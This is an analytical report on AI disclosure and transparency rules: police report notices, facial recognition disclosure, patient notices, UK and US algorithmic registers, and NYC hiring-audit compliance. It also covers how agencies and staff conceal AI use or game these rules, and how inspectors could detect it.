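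A lawyer for the trooper's department told ABC News that troopers must complete training, check each draft against the footage and correct any errors, and that a supervisor must review the report. None of these requirements appeared in the part of the notice that the news reports quote. The notice disclosed that AI had helped, but Fenzel needed to know which statements the AI had written and how anyone had checked them.

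The disclosure sentence California requires would have left him with the same problem, since "either fully or in part" covers everything from one tidied paragraph to an entire narrative. When SB 524 became law, the head of the state's public defenders' association said that everyone in the legal system deserved "to know who wrote the police report", according to the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. They can't learn that from the disclosure sentence. The retained draft can partly show it, but only if somebody can produce it in time, and a first hearing may be within a day or so of the arrest.

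A more informative notice might read: "Draft One wrote the first draft from body-camera audio. I added the observations about smell and balance. The original draft is stored under this report number." This would take longer to write than a fixed sentence, but software could fill in all but the second sentence.

The case also gave other officers a reason not to disclose their use of AI, since the hearing would probably have gone as usual if the trooper had left out the notice. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that by late November the county's prosecutors had emailed police agencies about AI disclosures in their narratives. EFF reported that prosecutors in King County, Washington, had already decided to reject all narratives written with AI's help. Their caution is understandable, but under such a policy an officer who admits to using AI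 will have the report rejected, and might have it accepted by saying nothing.

Fenzel's ruling is a single decision from an early hearing, and other courts may treat a similar notice as routine. A drafter can reduce the risk by stating in the rule what a notice means in court. For example, the rule could provide that a notice alone is not a reason to reject a report, and that the court may order the agency to produce the draft.

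### Facial recognition left out of the record

Police were leaving facial recognition out of their reports well before they used AI to write them. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns possible matches. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* reported on records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations that had used facial recognition. The newspaper found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. In some reports, police attributed the identification to "investigative means", and in others to a witness or an officer.

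One reason police gave was legal. A deputy chief in Coral Springs, Florida, said his department told officers not to mention facial recognition in written reports, because state public records law exempted investigative techniques from disclosure. Police also commonly argue that a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, which they must confirm with other evidence before making an arrest.

That argument works when the later evidence is independent, such as stolen goods in the suspect's home. It is much weaker when officers put the software's match in a photo line-up and ask a witness to choose. The software picks people who look like the offender, so a witness may easily mistake an innocent match for the offender. A defense lawyer who doesn't know the software was used can't raise this problem.

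Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that police and prosecutors have a less flattering reason to hide their use of AI, which is that courts could exclude or discount the results. They can hide it through parallel construction, which means building a second route to a suspect so that the first never appears in the file. By the time the defense sees the evidence, the case may rest on a confession or a vehicle that police found later. The article cites *Puloka*, a Washington State case in which the court excluded AI-enhanced video, but there the defense had offered the video and the prosecution had objected. The case is therefore evidence that courts can be strict about AI, but it does little to explain why officers omit it.

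A 2024 Maryland law requires prosecutors to tell the defense, during the exchange of evidence before trial, whether investigators used facial recognition. The duty falls on lawyers who already have to hand over evidence and can face professional consequences for failing to. But prosecutors can disclose only what they know, and an officer who writes "investigative means" may mislead them too.

An inspector can check compliance with such a law by starting from the software's search log, which should record the date, user and case number of each search. The inspector takes a random sample of searches that led to a charge and looks for the disclosure in each case file. Starting from the case files would miss the cases in which nobody wrote the search down.

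### Telling patients

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 2025 to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

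The exemption gives clinics a reason to have somebody check each message, which may protect patients better than a notice would. It also makes compliance hard to check. If a message has no notice, a clinician may have written it, a clinician may have reviewed an AI draft, or the clinic may have broken the law, and the patient can't tell which. The inspector needs a record of who approved the draft and how long it was open, because a doctor who approves a 200-word draft after two seconds has not read it.

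Texas is stricter and has two laws. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it creates and to disclose its use to patients. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients about AI used in their care by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. A clinic could try to meet that duty with a line on the registration form. The doctor would then have nothing to declare, and patients couldn't tell from the form whether AI was used in their own diagnosis.

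Before these laws, hospitals decided for themselves whether to tell patients about AI use. The *New York Times* reported in September 2024 that UC San Diego Health added a note to AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Other health systems whose doctors used AI this way, including Stanford Medicine and NYU Langone Health, decided that telling patients would do more harm than good. One worry was that patients would doubt sound advice even though their doctor had approved it.

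Patients' reactions only weakly support that worry. In a survey experiment at Duke University (Cavalier et al., 2025), people slightly preferred replies drafted by AI, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them. Most were satisfied either way. The messages were hypothetical, and a patient awaiting a cancer result might react more strongly. Still, a hospital that withholds the notice for fear of losing patients' trust is probably overestimating the damage.

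### The penalty for candour

In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments covering professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others. Those who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than those who did not mention it. Schilke and Reimann attribute much of the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, because readers saw the use of AI as a departure from the proper way to do the job.

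Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not stop readers from penalising people who disclosed using AI. The result for compulsory disclosure matters to rule-makers, who might have hoped that readers would not blame people for obeying a law. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among readers who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

Clinicians judge one another in much the same way. In a 2025 experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues, 276 clinicians each read about one fictional physician and rated that physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a physician who used no generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for deciding. Clinicians who had worked with a colleague for years would have better evidence of skill. But the order of the ratings suggests that doctors who use AI as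 a check would lose less standing if they disclosed how they used it than if they disclosed only that they used it.

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* and found that readers penalise novices more heavily than established professionals for declaring AI use. Established professionals can sometimes present it as a sign of efficiency. People also conceal AI use more in sensitive or high-stakes tasks. A rookie officer writing up a serious arrest would then have the strongest reason not to declare it, even though the notice matters most in such cases.

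The usual argument for declaring AI use is that being found out does more harm. Schilke and Reimann's last experiment supports this, since participants trusted people least when a third party exposed their AI use. SmarterArticles reported that a former Wyoming attorney general warned police there that it would be awful to lose a case because an officer had used AI without disclosing it. Wyoming had no law requiring disclosure at the time.

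Whether officers do better to declare their AI use depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose an officer loses 10 units of trust by declaring it and 15 if exposed. The expected loss from concealment is then 15 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure, so the officer loses less by concealing whenever *p* is below 10/15, or about 67 percent. If exposure also brings a disciplinary charge that raises the total loss to 100 units, the officer loses less by concealing only when *p* is below 10 percent.

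Police supervisors can't identify AI-assisted reports by reading them, so *p* is likely to be low unless someone checks the software's logs. The reply is therefore weak unless an agency compares its logs with its reports. A rule-maker could instead raise the penalty for concealment, but severe penalties may also frighten people who forgot to declare their use.

### What freelancers read into a policy

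People may also fail to declare AI use because they think they don't need to. Hwang and colleagues studied this among freelancers, who work without an employer's rules and depend on each client's approval. They interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed 100 more, and asked 145 clients similar questions. They then showed the clients' written AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what each policy allowed and what they would disclose.

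About 79 percent of the freelancers used AI. Their most common practice was passive disclosure, admitting to it only when a client asked. Clients generally wanted to be told without asking. The gap arose partly because nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed clients could usually spot AI just by looking at the work. One reasoned that clients who noticed and didn't object were giving "a silent 'yes'." Clients were much less sure that they could spot it, rating their confidence at 3.11 on a five-point scale.

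Expecting to be found out does not always lead people to declare their AI use. Many freelancers already thought discovery was likely but did not declare their use, because they believed they had nothing left to reveal. An agency that tells staff it can detect AI use should also tell them that they must still declare it.

The freelancers also misread the policies, especially those that allowed AI for some tasks and not others. They saw drafting an email as minor, while clients saw an email to a customer as major. Clients considered brainstorming major, but many freelancers thought it was minor. Both groups considered proofreading minor. A rule that requires a notice for "substantial" AI use would have the same problem, since an officer and a judge could disagree in good faith on whether rewriting a paragraph counts as substantial. Naming the tasks works better, for example by requiring a notice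 when AI drafts or rewrites any factual statement but not when it corrects spelling.

Awkwardly for rule-makers, freelancers were more willing to disclose their use of AI when a policy encouraged it, but clients most wanted disclosure when their policy discouraged or banned AI. San Diego's order includes a ban, so it falls into the second group. Clients with an explicit policy also tended to think disclosure was less necessary, perhaps because they assumed people would follow the policy.

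Unlike freelancers, police officers have supervisors, training and a signature that carries legal weight. A clear statute should also leave them less to guess than a client's two-line policy leaves a freelancer. But even lawyers and police administrators made errors in their summaries of SB 524, so clear text doesn't guarantee that people will understand it correctly.

### Declaration, automatic marking or retained drafts

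A rule-maker can ask staff to declare AI use, require the software to mark its output, or require the agency to keep the AI's draft. California combines all three to some extent. Each method fails in a different way, so an inspector needs a different check for each.

| Method | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Personal declaration | Staff forget, misread the rule or hide AI use | Logs link a report to AI, but the report has no notice |
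| Personal declaration | Staff add the notice to everything to be safe | Reports carry the notice, but no log or draft exists |
| Automatic marking | Staff delete the mark or copy text around it | The stored draft matches a report that has no mark |
| Automatic marking | Staff use a tool that adds no mark | An anonymous survey finds more AI use than the logs |
| Retained draft | The setting is off, or the draft went with the footage | The agency can't produce drafts for a sample of marked reports |
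| Retained draft | Nobody looks at the drafts | The log of downloads is empty |

The advantage of personal declaration is that only the officer knows which facts they saw and which they took from the AI draft. But the penalty for admitting AI use also does the most harm here, because it falls on careful officers rather than careless or dishonest ones.

Automatic marking applies to everyone who uses the tool, so officers can't gain an advantage over honest colleagues by staying silent, though readers may still trust marked reports less than unmarked ones. Staff don't have to remember anything, even on a night shift. The main weakness is that Axon can mark what its Draft One tool writes but not what an officer pastes in from a chatbot at home.

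Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that companies selling drafting software often sell other police technology too. These companies might prefer reports that leave out their products or show them in a good light. Stanley describes an incentive, not a known case, but that incentive is a good reason to have someone other than the vendor check the marks and logs.

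Keeping the AI draft provides the most information and depends least on the officer's honesty. A lawyer can compare it with the final report to see what the officer changed. If the two are identical, the officer's signature looks less convincing, although a good draft may need few changes. The draft helps only people who ask for it, so a defendant with an overworked lawyer may get nothing from it.

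A police department with a single approved tool should, by default, mark reports automatically, store the drafts, and include a short statement from the officer about what they added or checked. The department should lock the footer so that officers can't delete it without a supervisor's approval. An inspector can then compare two lists, one of reports that contain text from a stored draft and one of reports that carry the notice. If the first list has 1,000 reports and 900 of them are also on the second, a tenth of the notices are missing. The inspector should not count requests for drafts instead, because officers discard some drafts and write the report themselves.

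Neither list includes AI tools that the department doesn't know about. A survey can estimate their use without asking anyone to confess. Each officer privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but about half the officers will say "yes" because of the coin alone, so the share who used an unapproved tool is roughly:

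share who used it = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

If 120 of 200 officers answer "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, or 20 percent. The coin adds so much noise that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent. A small department would therefore learn little, but a state inspector who surveyed 2,000 officers could narrow the range to about 16 to 24 percent. If the result is far above what the logs show, tightening the rules on the approved tool will not help much, and the department should first find out why its officers prefer another one.

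## Getting agencies to publish records of the tools they use

A lawyer who reads an AI notice on a police report learns something about that report, but not which other tools the department uses. A public register is meant to supply that information by listing the AI or algorithmic tools that public bodies use, with a record for each. Frontline staff rarely write the records, but whoever does needs their help, because the people who bought a tool may not know how staff use it.

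### How a UK record is made

The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 as a voluntary template and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023, since updated), divides the work between several people.

An agency must first decide which of its tools are in scope. A tool is in scope if it has a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts directly with the public, like a chatbot on a council website. This depends more on how the tool is used than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text is probably out of scope in an archive, but it may be in scope if a department uses it to read application forms, since misread handwriting could cause someone to miss out on a service. In each central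 department, a named official identifies all the tools in scope.

For each tool, a lead then collects facts from the staff who use it, the data scientists who built it and any outside supplier. Once they have this information, most teams need three to five hours to write the record, not counting the time spent getting answers or any clearance by lawyers, data ethics staff, press officers and senior leaders. If a supplier is reluctant, the guidance recommends explaining that the questions are too general to reveal intellectual property. If the supplier still doesn't answer, the lead has to rely on whatever the purchase contract requires.

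The record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and has a couple of sentences on each point. In the guidance's invented example, a council explains that its software allocates secondary school places by applying published admissions criteria, and is meant to save labour and reduce errors. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It lists who is accountable for the tool and what role any supplier has, and gives more technical detail, including on data and performance.

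An agency can withhold some details, such as those that would harm law enforcement or help people cheat a fraud check. Under the guidance, it is better to redact some fields, with a brief reason for each, than to publish no record. The lead sends the cleared record to a central team, which publishes it once the tool is in a pilot or in full use.

Updating the record is the step most likely to fail, because the lead may have moved to another job by the time the tool changes. Because people leave, the guidance recommends listing a team's email address instead of an individual's. A drafter can also assign updates to a permanent post and list the events that require an update, such as a new model version, a new use or the tool's retirement.

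### What police said and what they published

For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from companies and consultancies that work with them. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, while the government was piloting the standard. Most interviewees saw some benefit in taking part in the standard. British police rely on public consent, and several interviewees thought openness would help keep it. Others hoped forces would learn from one another's tools and waste less money.

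They agreed that the scope was unclear. Some didn't know whether it covered software for personnel or maintenance, or tools already in use. They also disagreed about how much detail to give and when to give it. One thought a fixed annual update would be too infrequent for some tools and too frequent for others.

Many of their worries were about how the public would react. One officer pointed out that an accuracy of 60 percent "doesn't sound very good at all." That might still be better than officers achieve unaided, but readers can't know unless the record also includes the unaided figure. A drafter could require that figure wherever a force has measured it. Another officer was already receiving more freedom of information requests about AI, and feared that a record would alarm people without containing enough to reassure them.

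Interviewees also worried about the workload, although one commercial respondent said forces should be answering these questions anyway. Some forces depended on suppliers to explain their tools, and suppliers differed in what they would share. One supplier shared all its software with its police partners but said others treated their code as their main selling point. The standard calls for a general description, not code, which weakens that objection.

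Exemptions could make records uneven. One officer expected forces to differ in how rigorously they applied them, as they already did with freedom of information requests. There are good reasons for some exemptions. A commercial respondent described a tool that predicts from a few facts whether police can solve a crime, and suggested that a criminal who knew those facts could take care over just that evidence. The same respondent doubted that anyone would manipulate a domestic abuse tool this way, because emotions run too high in those cases.

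Zilka and colleagues warned that people who volunteered for the interviews may have been more favourable to transparency than most police. The interviewees also didn't include every level of seniority, so their views may not match those of chief officers. This is a serious gap because chief officers decide how their forces use AI.

Forces' actual submissions were much less encouraging. In September 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request listed every record that police had submitted, and there were only two. One described a domestic abuse risk tool at Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, and the other an analysis of sexual convictions at West Midlands Police. Both tools had been in the government's 2022 pilot, so no other force had submitted anything in about two years.

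By June 2026, the government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, let users filter by 37 organisations. The only police bodies among them were the same two, though either may have added records since 2024.

Police use far more tools than they have published records for. Statewatch's *England and Wales* describes Probable Futures, an academic project that mapped 70 uses of AI in criminal justice there, including 27 in active use. Some belong to prosecutors, prisons or probation services, so 70 is not the number of missing police records. But West Yorkshire Police aren't listed on the search page, even though they use a tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, which would almost certainly be in scope.

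### What changed when publication became a duty

Central government also published very little while the standard was voluntary. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on an official blog, reported 59 records in May 2025, of which 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months. The other six came from the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The blog dates the requirement to publish to 2024 and the article dates it to 2025, but most of the records came after the government announced it, whichever date is right.

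Departments also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year. The target left out the many public bodies attached to departments, tools adopted after March 2025, and any tool a department had failed to identify. *Working in the open*, a progress page from Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, therefore overstates the result when it describes it as "a full picture" of central government services.

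Police still have no duty to publish records of the tools they use. The government plans a separate police registry, run by PoliceAI, a new national centre. According to a Home Office factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the registry will describe what each tool does, why police use it, its risks and how forces reduce them. The government "expects" every chief constable to complete it and "will act" if they don't, but the factsheet doesn't specify what action. Statewatch takes this to mean that the registry won't be compulsory.

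Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reported that a first version was due in autumn 2026, but PoliceAI does not appear to have announced a launch by early December. In November, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The announcement covers testing for bias and a legal code of practice but does not mention a duty to publish records. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a parliamentary inquiry into police technology three weeks later, so the plans may still change.

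### How US federal records changed from year to year

US federal agencies must by law list their uses of AI, so their inventories show what can go wrong after records exist. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped and written over but still shows traces of the earlier text.

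The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. The number of fields in each entry rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36. Entries had no permanent identifier, so the researchers matched them by names and descriptions and checked doubtful pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. To avoid blaming agencies for changes in the form, they compared only answers that the rules required in both years.

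The White House budget office sets the questions, and it changed many of them after the change of administration.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI can act without direct human involvement | Asked | Dropped |
| Whether documentation is available for review | Asked | Dropped |
| Computing resources | Four questions | Dropped |
| Training for the tool's operators | Not asked | Asked for deployed high-impact uses |
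| Type of AI | Not asked | Chosen from a fixed list |
| Common commercial tools | Reported use by use | Agency ticks a list of tasks |

The last change affects some of the most widely used software. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about the data or oversight involved in each use.

An entry's risk category also determined which questions the agency had to answer. In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting people's rights or safety. By 2025, 44 of these were no longer in the top category, so agencies didn't have to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Agencies moved 16 of the 44 to a category that required a written reason. They moved the other 28 to "not high-impact", which didn't require one, and gave no reason for 18 of them. The required reasons were often boilerplate. The Department of Justice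 used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries that required one.

Agencies also changed or removed earlier answers without explanation. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results, medications and social history. In 2025 it left that field blank, though nothing in the entry indicates that the tool had changed. The Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that people could contest its Hurricane Score, which could affect how strict a person's requirements were. A year later it reported that the law ruled out an appeal.

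On four questions that agencies had to answer in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89 percent of the new answers and another accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. For example, Justice left the question on personal information blank for every entry in 2024 and for none in 2025, while Veterans Affairs went from nearly complete answers to 159 blanks. This pattern suggests that someone at the centre of each department decided how to handle the question, or made a mistake in submitting the file. Gaps caused by overworked project teams would probably be scattered across many agencies.

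Das and colleagues relied on published documents, so they can describe how the record changed but not why officials made each choice. Some answers were probably blank because the work was unfinished. After an April 2026 deadline, Veterans Affairs completed its answers on risk management for most uses and moved the others into categories that didn't require answers. The inventories alone can't show whether agencies sometimes reclassify tools to avoid questions.

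In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed had incomplete or inaccurate data. Its finding predates the two larger releases, so it can't show whether accuracy has improved. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their AI use since February 2025, but the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that university researchers found many of them hard to locate or uninformative.

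### Why records are missing or thin

The best explanation for missing records is that agencies had no duty to publish them. UK departments published at most six records while publication was voluntary and dozens once it was mandatory. The duty came with a named official in each department, a central team to help and, later, a public deadline, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. Fines don't seem to have been necessary, since the Government Digital Service describes support sessions and targets but mentions no penalties.

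Police might also publish so little because they have more to keep secret than most public bodies. But that can't explain why councils, which don't run covert operations, have hardly done better. Only nine of the more than 300 councils in England appear on the government's search page.

Unclear scope seems to be a smaller reason for not publishing than the interviews suggested. In response to the pilots and interviews, the government published clearer guidance on scope, exemptions and the level of detail, but no new force had submitted a record by September 2024. Scope probably matters more once publication is compulsory, because an agency then has to decide about every doubtful tool. In the US inventory, two Justice Department offices listed PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, but only one classified it as high-impact.

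Lack of staff explains delays better than it explains years without a record. If a force had 20 tools in scope and needed five hours to write each record, the writing would take 100 hours. Even if collecting the facts and getting clearance took four times as long as the writing, the whole job would take 500 hours, or a little over three months for one person. A large force could spare that time. Lack of knowledge is harder to fix, because a force that doesn't fully understand its tools couldn't complete Tier 2 however many hours it had. Statewatch quotes William Webster, the government official who oversees biometric and surveillance technologies, as saying that forces are acquiring powerful technology without fully understanding it.

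If few people read the records, agencies are more likely to publish thin or outdated ones than to publish none. Vendors filling in the GovAI FactSheet at least hoped to attract buyers, but a police analyst may never hear from anyone who has read a record. There is little evidence either way. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated how the records affect public trust in March 2026, but its progress page gives no results.

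Unwillingness is the hardest explanation to test, because a reluctant police force can always say it is short of staff. Zilka and colleagues also warn that under a compulsory scheme, people who see no value in it may provide only the minimum. Before the police registry becomes routine, a government could run some fairly cheap tests to find out which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
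|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | Draft a record for the force and ask it only to correct and approve it | The force still declines |
| Unclear scope | Ask staff in several forces to classify the same 20 tools | They disagree about many of them |
| Lack of staff | Pay for a record writer in a randomly chosen half of forces | Those forces publish far more |
| No duty | Start the duty a year earlier in some forces than in others | Records increase only where the duty has begun |
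| Few readers | Pass on readers' questions to a random half of teams | Those teams write fuller records and update them more often |

The results could overlap, because a force might refuse to approve a ready-made draft when nobody there understands the tool well enough to check it. The tester should therefore ask for the reason for each refusal as well as counting refusals.

### Estimating what is missing and out of date

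An inspector can't judge a register by its length without knowing how many tools the agency uses. Two independent lists can provide an estimate. One might come from purchase records and the other from asking frontline staff which tools they use. If the lists are independent, then:

total number of tools ≈ tools on list A × tools on list B ÷ tools on both lists

Suppose purchase records show 40 tools in scope, staff name 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. If the register has records for 15 tools, about three-quarters of the tools are missing from it. The true total is probably higher than 60, because an expensive, well-known tool is likely to be on both lists, while a free chatbot that staff would rather not mention may be on neither.

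The inspector needs earlier versions of the records to identify outdated ones. Das and colleagues recommend giving every tool a permanent identifier, keeping old answers visible, and requiring a reason whenever a tool changes risk category. They also want the public file to show whether a blank breaks the rules, is awaiting an update, is protected by law, or belongs to a question that no longer applies. These changes would take little work compared with filling in 3,611 entries.

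The inspector should also read a sample of records to the staff who use the tools. In 2024, Veterans Affairs compared a tool called Nediser to a junior radiologist who drafts reports for a senior colleague to review. In 2025, it wrote only that the system "always requires human in the loop." A radiologist could confirm or deny the 2024 description in a minute by saying whether a senior colleague reviews each draft. The 2025 description is so general that it would still be accurate if the review had been reduced to a single click.

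## Telling real compliance from gaming

A vague phrase such as "human in the loop" may hide a weak review or understate a thorough one. An inspector who suspects gaming therefore needs evidence from outside the disclosure, such as software logs, earlier versions of a form or another organisation's records.

Gaming takes at least five forms, which leave different traces.

| What staff or managers do | Documented case | Trace | Innocent explanation |
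|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that a tool falls outside the rule | New York police called new tools "enhancements" of old ones | The tool is in use but has no disclosure of its own | The rule really does exempt it |
| Use boilerplate | 33 of 36 New York police policies gave the same answer on health and safety | Identical sentences about very different tools | The facts are the same for each tool |
| Adjust inputs to get a wanted score | Caseworkers inflated foster children's ratings to raise foster parents' pay | Scores bunch on the favourable side of a threshold | Staff corrected bad data |
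| Record a stock reason for every override | Nearest case: the US Justice Department justified the risk category of 32 AI uses with one sentence | One reason covers most decisions, whatever is in the files | The same reason often applies |
| Have another body run the tool | Police in Austin, Texas, got facial recognition results from a neighbouring force | The search is in the neighbour's records but not the force's own | The rule allows outside help |

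### Mistakes, exemptions and corrections

When an agency makes honest mistakes, some tend to help it and others to hurt it. The California police departments that told officers to put an AI notice on every page had misread the law, but the mistake made more work for them, so nobody would suspect gaming. If nearly all of an agency's errors save it work or embarrassment, an inspector has more reason to doubt that they are accidents.

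Using an exemption that the legislature chose to include in a law is compliance. Pittsburgh's 2020 ban on police facial recognition does not apply to software that other police departments produce or share. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) quotes a council member, Ricky Burgess, who pointed this out at the meeting that passed the ban. Pittsburgh officers who use another department's results are following the law as written, and only the council can remove the exemption.

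A caseworker who changes an input may be fixing bad data, for instance by removing a jailed father whom the tool counts as living at home. To tell this from manipulation, an inspector can check whether the evidence was in the file before the change, and whether the caseworker also makes corrections that raise scores.

Motive matters mainly when the agency is considering punishment. If a disclosure is useless to its readers, the agency should rewrite it, whether the author was gaming the requirement, careless or badly briefed.

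### Employers who decide that the rule does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. It relies on applicants, journalists and other regulators to react to what employers publish.

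The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their managers use the score.

The employment law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law* that employers are properly outside the law if human managers play the predominant role. That seems a fair reading. A company would be using a lawful exemption if it changed its hiring process so that managers really did decide, but it would be gaming the law if it changed only its description of the process.

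An inspector with access to hiring records can test the claim that managers play the predominant role by counting how often they depart from the tool's ranking. If they interviewed exactly the top ten candidates for 50 jobs in a row, the claim looks doubtful. But good managers may agree with a good tool, so the inspector should also ask them to assess some applications without seeing the scores. If they then choose quite different people from those the tool ranked highest, the ranking probably determined their earlier choices.

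### Why a missing notice proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both.

Of the 391 employers, 18 posted an audit, but nobody knows how many used a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 employers used such a tool, but 9 percent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

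They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is out of scope, or may send notices by email or post, which the law allows. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Or it may have posted everything somewhere applicants are unlikely to look. The students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that only applicants receive.

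Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using these tools for New York City jobs in order to comply, which is a real change in conduct. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, so a posted audit doesn't establish that the law applied.

The published results were remarkably favourable. Each audit reports impact ratios:

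impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below that line. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2 percent of the data, which the city's rules permit.

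The tools may be that fair, or employers may have stopped using the unfair ones. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well recommend this, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case built on a bad audit could cost much more. An employer that uses a tool but withholds its audit is breaking the law, but applicants can't tell it from an employer with no tool.

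A much longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, ran into the same difficulty. They spent hundreds of hours on it and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software above 98 percent. Such software doesn't necessarily score applicants, so the gap doesn't measure evasion. They also found that many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and that the tools' impact ratios could often fall below 0.8 depending on who the missing applicants were. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, overwriting it, so an inspector who wants to compare years has to save copies.

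### What the city's own inspectors missed

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

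In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits, Timko and Schmidt describe problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and posting. The city's reviewers had largely ignored their own formal procedures and the technical experts available to them, which suggests that they missed much of what was visible in the material they reviewed.

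More careful reading would still not have exposed the employers that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them, because the department took its 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. It relied on complaints to find the others, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Any complaints they did make might not have got through, since 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

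The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because it had so few ways of receiving such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Enforcement may still get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, told clients to expect more aggressive action from the department in general.

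Lawmakers can make an employer's silence informative by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short declaration that either links to its audit or names its hiring software and explains why the law doesn't cover it. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law, and one that gave a false reason would have left a written record of it. The city could check the declarations against software vendors' customer lists.

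### Repeated wording in police policies

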